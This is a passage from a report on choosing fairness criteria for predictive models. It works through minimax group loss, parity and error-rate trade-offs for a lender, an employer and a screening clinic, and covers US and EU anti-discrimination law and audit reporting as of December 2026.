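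If two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 30% and 10%, one round with η = 1 changes their weights to about 55% and 45%. With K groups, ln K/(2ε²) rounds bring the worst group's loss within ε of the lowest possible. For two groups and ε = 0.05, that is 139 rounds. The proof assumes that each round finds the best model for the current weights, which is possible for linear regression with squared error. Errors in yes-or-no predictions are much harder to minimise, so Diana and colleagues train on a smoother substitute and call the method a principled heuristic in that setting.

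The lender example shows why the final model is random. Suppose the lender must apply one threshold to everyone's original scores. A threshold of 0.15 makes no errors on A but misclassifies 30% of B, and −0.15 does the reverse. The algorithm raises the weight of whichever group just had the higher error, so it switches between the two thresholds. Using each half the time gives both groups an expected error rate of 15%. No single threshold has a lower worst-group error, and a fixed threshold of 0 achieves the same 15% without randomness.

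Many models can share the same worst-group loss, and some of them make avoidable errors in the other groups. In the earlier case where the scores rank A perfectly but carry no information about B, B's error rate cannot go below 30%, so every model with 30% error in B and at most 30% in A is a minimax solution. One of these models needlessly refuses half of A's qualified applicants. Diana and colleagues therefore give a second algorithm, which minimises overall loss subject to a cap on each group's loss. This is bounded group loss again, with the cap set at the minimax value or higher.

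### Minimax and equal losses

No equal-loss model gives any group a lower loss than a minimax model does. If a model gives every group the same loss, c, then the minimax model's worst-group loss is at most c, so every group's loss under the minimax model is at most c. One could therefore find the best equal-loss model by starting from a minimax solution and adding errors to the groups that do better than the worst.

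Sometimes the two aims coincide. *Scalable Min-Max Optimization via Primal-Dual Exact Pareto Optimization* (2025) proves that a model is minimax optimal if its group losses are equal and no other model has a lower loss in every group. Any model with a smaller worst-group loss would have a lower loss in every group, which the second condition rules out. The repaired lender has a 15% error rate in both groups, but it fails the second condition because the error-free lender does better in both.

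Diana and colleagues compared minimax and equal errors on COMPAS, a dataset on criminal defendants, with groups defined by race and by sex. Under minimax, the groups' error rates on the training data ranged from about 29.5% to 32.5%. An existing method for equalising errors raised every group's rate to between 38% and 39%. By the argument above, a developer who could add errors to one group at a time should have been able to equalise the rates at 32.5%, so the extra six points probably come from the simple model or the training method.

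Minimax can still increase the better-off group's loss. In an experiment on predicting violent crime in US communities, mostly white communities began with a mean squared error of 0.005, the lowest of any group. The algorithm reduced the error for mostly Black communities, the highest of any group, to slightly under 0.02, while the error for mostly white communities rose to slightly below that. The worst-off group gained, so this isn't levelling down, but the overall error also rose.

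### Loss limits and positive rates

The lender can reduce the worst group's error to zero by setting a separate threshold for each group and accepting 60% of A and 30% of B. Under parity, Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that this error is at least 15%. Repair also requires knowing each applicant's group, so both methods use the same information.

A cap on errors still allows a wide range of positive rates. Since the lender ranks each group perfectly, a group's error rate is the distance between its positive rate and its base rate.

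| Cap on each group's error | Smallest possible gap in positive rates | Largest possible gap in positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30 points | 30 points |
| 5% | 20 points | 40 points |
| 10% | 10 points | 50 points |
| 15% | 0 points | 60 points |

A strict cap on the worst group's loss forces the lender to keep a gap in positive rates, while a loose cap allows almost any gap. With a cap of 15%, both the original lender and the repaired lender pass. A developer with a reason to care about positive rates needs a separate constraint on them.

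### What a loss limit depends on

A loss limit depends on the labels. If the lender's records are wrong in the way the previous section supposed, the minimax solution reproduces their errors, whereas total repair avoids them. Minimax training can't correct these errors, because it raises the weight of the group whose records the model fits worst, and those records may be the least reliable.

The minimax solution also depends on the penalty for each kind of error. When the scores carry no information about B, the solution under ordinary error rates is to refuse everyone in B. If refusing a qualified person counts as five times as bad as accepting an unqualified one, refusing everyone in B gives an average loss of 1.5 per applicant and accepting everyone gives 0.7, so the solution is to accept everyone in B. A lender and its applicants would probably choose different penalties.

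Capping only one kind of error still involves a trade-off with overall error. Diana and colleagues point out that a model can reach a false positive rate of zero in every group by never making a positive prediction. On the COMPAS dataset, this raised the overall error to 44%. Capping every group's false positive rate at 5% gave an overall error of 39%. The model with the lowest overall error had a false positive rate of about 37% in its worst group.

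A group that is hard to predict can dominate training. If one group's loss stays at 30% however much weight it gets, and another's stays at 5%, then with a step size of η = 0.1 the ratio of their weights grows about twelvefold in 100 rounds. When the groups share a model, predictions for the easier group can get worse in exchange for a very small gain for the harder group. Looser caps for noisier groups, which Agarwal and colleagues allow, prevent this. However, they also build the difference in prediction quality into the target, and the developer has to know that the higher loss comes from noise rather than a shortage of data.

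A group's loss on new people can differ from its training loss, and the possible gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the group's size. The smallest group therefore limits how reliably a model can guarantee a maximum loss for every group. Diana and colleagues report that losses on training and new data agree closely when groups have at least a few thousand records.

Minimax training may change nothing when models are very flexible. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, notes that some models are already minimax optimal after ordinary training, so minimax methods produce indistinguishable results. This happens, for example, when a model fits every training label perfectly, because each group's training loss is then zero. Any difference between the groups appears only on new data. The toolkit can instead choose decision thresholds that maximise the lowest group accuracy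 and then, among those, the overall accuracy. If the developer measures those accuracies on data the model has not seen, the worst group can be identified again.

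## Which criterion should a developer choose?

The right criterion depends on what the decision does, how good the records are and which laws apply. Six questions narrow the choice, and the answers lead to different criteria for a loan, a job interview and a medical screening programme.

### Six questions

The choice depends on what the positive decision does for the person who gets it. Equal positive rates are a reasonable aim if the decision is worth about the same to everyone, as an interview is. If the decision can hurt people who don't qualify, as a loan can, the developer needs to look at errors.

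Error rates are only as informative as the labels used to calculate them. Some labels record events, such as a missed payment or a biopsy result, while a performance rating records a manager's opinion. The best evidence of label quality is an independent check of a random sample of records from each group. If the check shows that more than half of the recorded gap is false, parity will probably make fewer real mistakes than matching the records, as it did for the lender. If qualified people are missing from one group's records at random, equal opportunity is safer. If nobody can check the labels, a loss limit is no more reliable than equal opportunity, and the developer could instead use conditional demographic parity with a feature that people trust.

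The choice depends partly on whether the number of positive decisions is fixed. A lender can make more loans when it finds more good applicants, but a college with 100 places can't admit 120 people. When the number is fixed, one group can gain places only if another loses them. The organisation also can't close a gap by refusing more people, because it will fill the places anyway.

The developer also has to decide which error costs more, and to whom. Suppose a wrong acceptance costs a and a wrong refusal costs r. Accepting someone is worthwhile if their chance of a positive label is above

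a / (a + r).

If a wrong acceptance is five times as bad as a wrong refusal, the cut-off is 5/6, or about 83%. If the ratio is reversed, it is 1/6, or about 17%. The organisation and the people it assesses may weigh these errors differently, so it is worth calculating the cut-off for both.

If one organisation applies a single cut-off fixed in advance, equality at that cut-off is enough. If the cut-off changes with budgets, or several organisations use the same scores, the developer should check the rates it has chosen to equalise at every cut-off that anyone is likely to use. For positive rates, strong demographic parity meets this need because it requires them to be equal at every cut-off.

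Finally, the choice depends on whether the system may use group membership when it makes a decision. Total repair, separate thresholds and Hardt and colleagues' adjustment for equal opportunity all use it. A lender that may not use it has to apply one threshold to everyone, and with the scores in the running example, any single threshold produces errors in at least one group.

### Five rules for the same lender

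The table gives the lender's results under five rules, with A first and B second. The last two columns show average losses per applicant. In one, a wrong acceptance is five times as bad as a wrong refusal, and in the other the penalties are reversed.

| Rule | Positive rate | True positive rate | Error rate | Loss, wrong acceptance costs 5 | Loss, wrong refusal costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
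| Unrepaired | 75% and 15% | 100% and 50% | 15% and 15% | 0.75 and 0.15 | 0.15 and 0.75 |
| Repaired to parity | 45% and 45% | 75% and 100% | 15% and 15% | 0.15 and 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.15 |
| Parity with equal opportunity | 60% and 60% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 30% | 0 and 1.50 | 0 and 0.30 |
| Each group at its base rate | 60% and 30% | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Refusing everyone | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% | 60% and 30% | 0.60 and 0.30 | 3.00 and 1.50 |

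Refusing everyone satisfies strong demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. A developer who looked only at gaps between groups would approve it.

The penalties also change which parity rule is better. Total repair has a combined loss of 0.90 in both cases, while parity with equal opportunity has a combined loss of 1.50 when wrong acceptances are penalized more heavily and 0.30 when wrong refusals are.

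Accepting each group at its base rate does best in every column because the lender ranks people perfectly and we assume in the table that the records are correct. If the records were biased in the way supposed earlier, total repair would do better.

### Consumer lending: cap each group's loss

Defaults can hurt borrowers, so giving groups equal numbers of loans may not help them equally. Repayment is recorded, so it provides better labels than opinions do, but applicants the lender refused have no repayment record. The number of loans isn't fixed, and the approval threshold changes with the lender's cost of funds.

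These answers support a cap on each group's loss, with defaults weighted by their cost. Parity wouldn't help, since total repair only moves the bad loans from group A to group B.

A cap on each group's loss isn't enough. If a bad loan costs five times as much as a missed good one, and the lender must use one threshold for both groups, 0.15 minimizes total cost. At that threshold, every qualified person in A gets a loan and nobody in B does. B's loss is 0.30, so the policy would meet a cap of 0.60. The lender therefore also needs to set a minimum true positive rate for each group, and this policy would fail any minimum above zero.

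Meeting that minimum with one threshold requires better information. The lender could start by lending to 40 people who score just below 0.15, about 20 from each group. Everyone in B would repay and everyone in A would default. The lender would make about 20 bad loans, but it would learn that the same score means different things in A and B. It could then look for variables that explain the difference, such as a record of rent payments, and build a score that means the same thing for everybody.

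### Job applicants: equal rates at the interview stage

Suppose an employer has the same 2,000 applicants and the same scores, but can interview only 200 people. The labels are past managers' ratings, which nobody has checked. Missing a good candidate is probably worse than spending an hour of an interviewer's time.

If the employer ranks everyone by the original scores, all 200 interviews go to A. If it interviews the top 100 from each group instead, all 200 candidates are still qualified, since each group has at least 300 qualified people. Equal opportunity would give about 133 interviews to A and 67 to B, so 22% of qualified people in each group would get one. Under all three policies, the employer turns away 700 qualified people.

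Parity does not lower the quality of the shortlist here because interview places are scarce. It would begin to do so only above 600 interviews, when the next candidate from B would be unqualified while qualified people in A were still waiting. This depends on a good ranking within each group. If B's scores were unrelated to qualification, only about 30 of its 100 interviewees would be qualified.

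Equal positive rates are therefore a reasonable target for the shortlist, especially when the employer distrusts the ratings. But US employers can't lawfully reach it by adjusting test scores based on race or sex. They can instead change the tool for everyone, starting with requirements that don't predict performance. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees.

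The appropriate criterion can change between choosing whom to interview and choosing whom to hire. Hiring someone who can't do the work may hurt both the employer and the person hired, so an employer choosing among interviewed candidates has more reason to consider errors.

### Medical screening: a minimum share of cases found

In medical screening, a positive decision means further tests. Those tests help people who have the disease, but they take up healthy people's time, worry them and sometimes put them through an invasive procedure. Disease rates often differ between groups for reasons unrelated to biased records. Parity would then mean testing too few people in the group with more disease, or too many in the other.

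A missed diagnosis is the main harm, so the true positive rate, which doctors call sensitivity, matters most. In the earlier cancer example, the system found 90 of every 100 cases in one group and 60 in the other. Suppose 100 of 1,000 people in the second group have the disease, and lowering the clinic's threshold would give these results.

| People flagged | Cases found | False alarms | Extra false alarms per extra case |
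|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 60 | 90 | |
| 250 | 80 | 170 | 4 |
| 450 | 90 | 360 | 19 |

If a missed case is five times as bad as a false alarm, flagging 250 people is worthwhile but flagging 450 is not. The clinic should therefore set a minimum sensitivity of 80% in every group and leave the better-served group at 90%. Equal opportunity would require the clinic either to flag 450 people or to miss more cases in the better-served group. If a missed case is twenty times as bad as a false alarm, flagging 450 is also worthwhile, and the minimum should be 90%.

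The clinic may not have the capacity for 100 more follow-up tests. It would then have to take those tests from people elsewhere whose chance of disease is lower.

Sensitivity is also easy to overstate. Biopsies confirm disease in people whom the system flagged, but a missed case enters the records only if somebody finds it later. Suppose the system finds 60 of 100 cases and doctors never discover 20 of the 40 it missed. Its sensitivity then appears to be 60 of 80, or 75%, when it is really 60%. The error will be largest in groups with poor access to doctors, so their results may look better than they are. Following up a random sample of unflagged people in each group would correct this.

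### United States law in December 2026

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than others without sufficient justification. Equalising positive rates makes a disparate-impact claim less likely, but using group-specific scores to do it makes a disparate-treatment claim more likely.

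In employment, both claims come from Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. A Justice Department opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), sets out the statute's three steps for disparate impact:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
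3. The claimant shows that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

The four-fifths rule served as a rough test for the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer who accepted 60% of applicants from group A and 30% from group B would have a ratio of 50% and fail the test, even if every decision were correct.

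On 8 December 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 to rescind the guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule (TrustList, *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*). The National Law Review reported that the commission's July agenda had projected that the change would take effect in January 2027 and would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. The federal government's personnel office had already removed references to the guidelines from its own hiring rules on 31 July (NT Lakis, *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*). Disparate-impact liability remains because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991, and the EEOC can't repeal a statute.

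Total repair, by contrast, can treat applicants differently solely because of their group. After repair, the lender refuses an applicant in A who scored 0.05 and accepts an applicant in B with the same score. For employment tests, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 expressly forbids adjusting scores, or using different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Changes that apply to everyone can be legally risky too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven, Connecticut, had discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam on which white firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court found disparate treatment because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would make it liable for disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose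 is to alter racial balance. It would also presume that selection procedures are job-related and require claimants to prove with particular evidence that an equally effective alternative exists.

Former equal-employment officials dispute this reading. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, they argue that the *Ricci* majority had already reconciled the two kinds of claim, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence by Justice Scalia that no other justice joined. Until courts settle the matter, an employer who changes a tool should be able to show that the change makes it better at predicting performance.

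The opinion followed Executive Order 14281 of 23 April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025). The order made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give enforcement of such liability low priority. According to Crowell & Moring's *President Trump Issues Executive Order Deprioritizing Disparate Impact Theory of Discrimination* (2025), the order's rationale was that this liability all but forces organisations to balance by race. The order also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*.

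In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money. The Education Department dropped its own rule in July 2026 (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026), and the Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact cases in August (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). The EEOC also rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer use good-faith reliance on those guidelines as a defence.

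For lenders, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has rewritten Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, so that from 21 July 2026 it no longer recognises disparate impact (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The change matters most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*, 2026), and state laws still apply. A suit in the federal court for the District of Columbia seeks to overturn the rule (National Consumer Law Center, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*). The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still bans disparate treatment, so repairing credit scores by race or sex remains legally risky.

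New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools. The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, which is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. For tools that produce scores, the city's rules replace the selection rate with the share of the group that scores above the median of everyone tested. The median of the lender's scores is −0.05, which 80% of A and 20% of B exceed, so B's impact ratio is 0.25. After total repair it would be 1. The city sets no minimum ratio. The calculation doesn't use labels, so the audit can't show whether a tool makes more mistakes about one group. It also tests parity at only one threshold, the median.

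### European Union law

Under the EU's equality directives, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people of a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the organisation can show that the rule has a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The directives contain no numerical threshold like the four-fifths rule. They cover race in both employment and services such as lending, but age and religion only in employment.

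On this legal basis, Wachter and colleagues argue that developers should justify bias-preserving criteria, since decisions that reproduce a recorded disparity can be discriminatory on their face. They cite a related European Court of Human Rights case about Czech schools, where Roma children made up 50–90% of some special-school classes although Roma people were about 2% of the population.

An accurate model with unequal positive rates can therefore be lawful in the EU, but the organisation has to justify it. Error figures for each group would help show that the model is appropriate for its aim. If a comparable model had a smaller gap in positive rates, it would be harder to argue that the original was necessary. Group-specific thresholds risk direct discrimination, which has few defences other than positive action.

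The EU's AI Act doesn't prescribe a fairness criterion. It treats recruitment and credit scoring as high-risk uses. From 2 December 2027, providers of such systems will have to examine their training data for possible bias and, where appropriate, tell users how well a system performs for particular groups. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed these duties to that date.

### Less discriminatory alternatives

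In the third step of a US disparate-impact case, the claimant has to prove that another model would do the job as well with a smaller gap. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that the claimant usually can't afford to train a rival model, and the developer can often keep its data and model secret.

One proposal is to estimate whether a less discriminatory model is possible without building it. The method plots every achievable model by its overall loss and its gap in positive rates. The lower edge of the plot, the Pareto frontier, shows the smallest loss achievable at each gap. If the disputed model lies well above the frontier, less discriminatory alternatives exist. If it lies on the frontier, narrowing the gap would reduce accuracy.

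Cen and colleagues derived a formula for an upper bound on the frontier as a function of model size and the amount of training data. A claimant can fit the formula to as few as seven small models and extrapolate to the disputed model. The claimant needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the disputed model's size and how much data the developer used. The formula assumes the data were generated by a particular process, but it held up in simulations that violated those assumptions. Developers can also use the method before any lawsuit.

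If the lender may use group membership, it has an alternative in the base-rate rule in the table, which sets separate thresholds. If it must apply one threshold to its existing scores, it can't narrow the gap without making more mistakes, so a claimant would need to show that better variables were available. A court that accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's reading also might not treat an estimated frontier as particular evidence of an alternative.

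Judging alternatives by overall loss is risky when one group is small. In the earlier case where A made up 90% of applicants, total repair would count as a less discriminatory alternative even though it more than doubles B's error rate. Anyone searching for alternatives should also compare the loss in each group.

Auditors need the right resources as well as the right measure. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes. They then trained neural networks of varying size to estimate each gap from 4 to 100 queries, with or without access to the classifier's internal workings. More queries and larger networks improved the estimates more than deeper access did. Access mattered most in a separate test that checked whether a company had answered a query with the model's response to a different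 input. An outside auditor may be able to measure a gap without seeing inside a model if the company answers honestly.

These were small classifiers with five input features, and the gap was the difference in average predictions, which measures weak demographic parity. Auditing group losses also requires labels. To measure a gap in positive rates to within about 5 percentage points, an auditor needs roughly 770 people from each group. Measuring a gap in true positive rates equally well requires roughly 770 qualified people from each group, so if 30% of B is qualified, the auditor needs labels for about 2,600 people in B.

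### What to report

Whichever criterion a developer chooses, the report should give these figures for every group, before and after any adjustment:

- the number of people, and how many of them have a known outcome
- the positive rate
- the false positive rate and the false negative rate
- the average loss, with the penalty for each kind of error

Both error rates are needed because one can rise while the other falls, leaving the total unchanged, as happens when the lender repairs its scores.

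Developers should report a margin of error for each figure, particularly for small groups. A true positive rate of 50% is accurate to within about 6 points if B has 300 qualified people, but only to within about 18 points if it has 30. Developers should also repeat the figures at every threshold that users are likely to choose, and explain who produced the labels and how they were checked. If they inferred people's groups, for example from names and addresses, they should say so, because mistakes in the inferred groups distort every comparison.

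US employers must decide who sees such a report. On the day it voted on the selection guidelines, the EEOC also voted to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) quotes the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, as saying that employers break the law if such data motivate a decision even in part. Lucas thinks only a company's lawyers and human resources staff should know its employees' race and gender. An employer could share the group figures with those staff and with auditors, but not with the people who choose candidates.

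The report should also count the people whose decisions changed. Total repair changes 600 of the lender's 2,000 decisions, and half of the new decisions are wrong.
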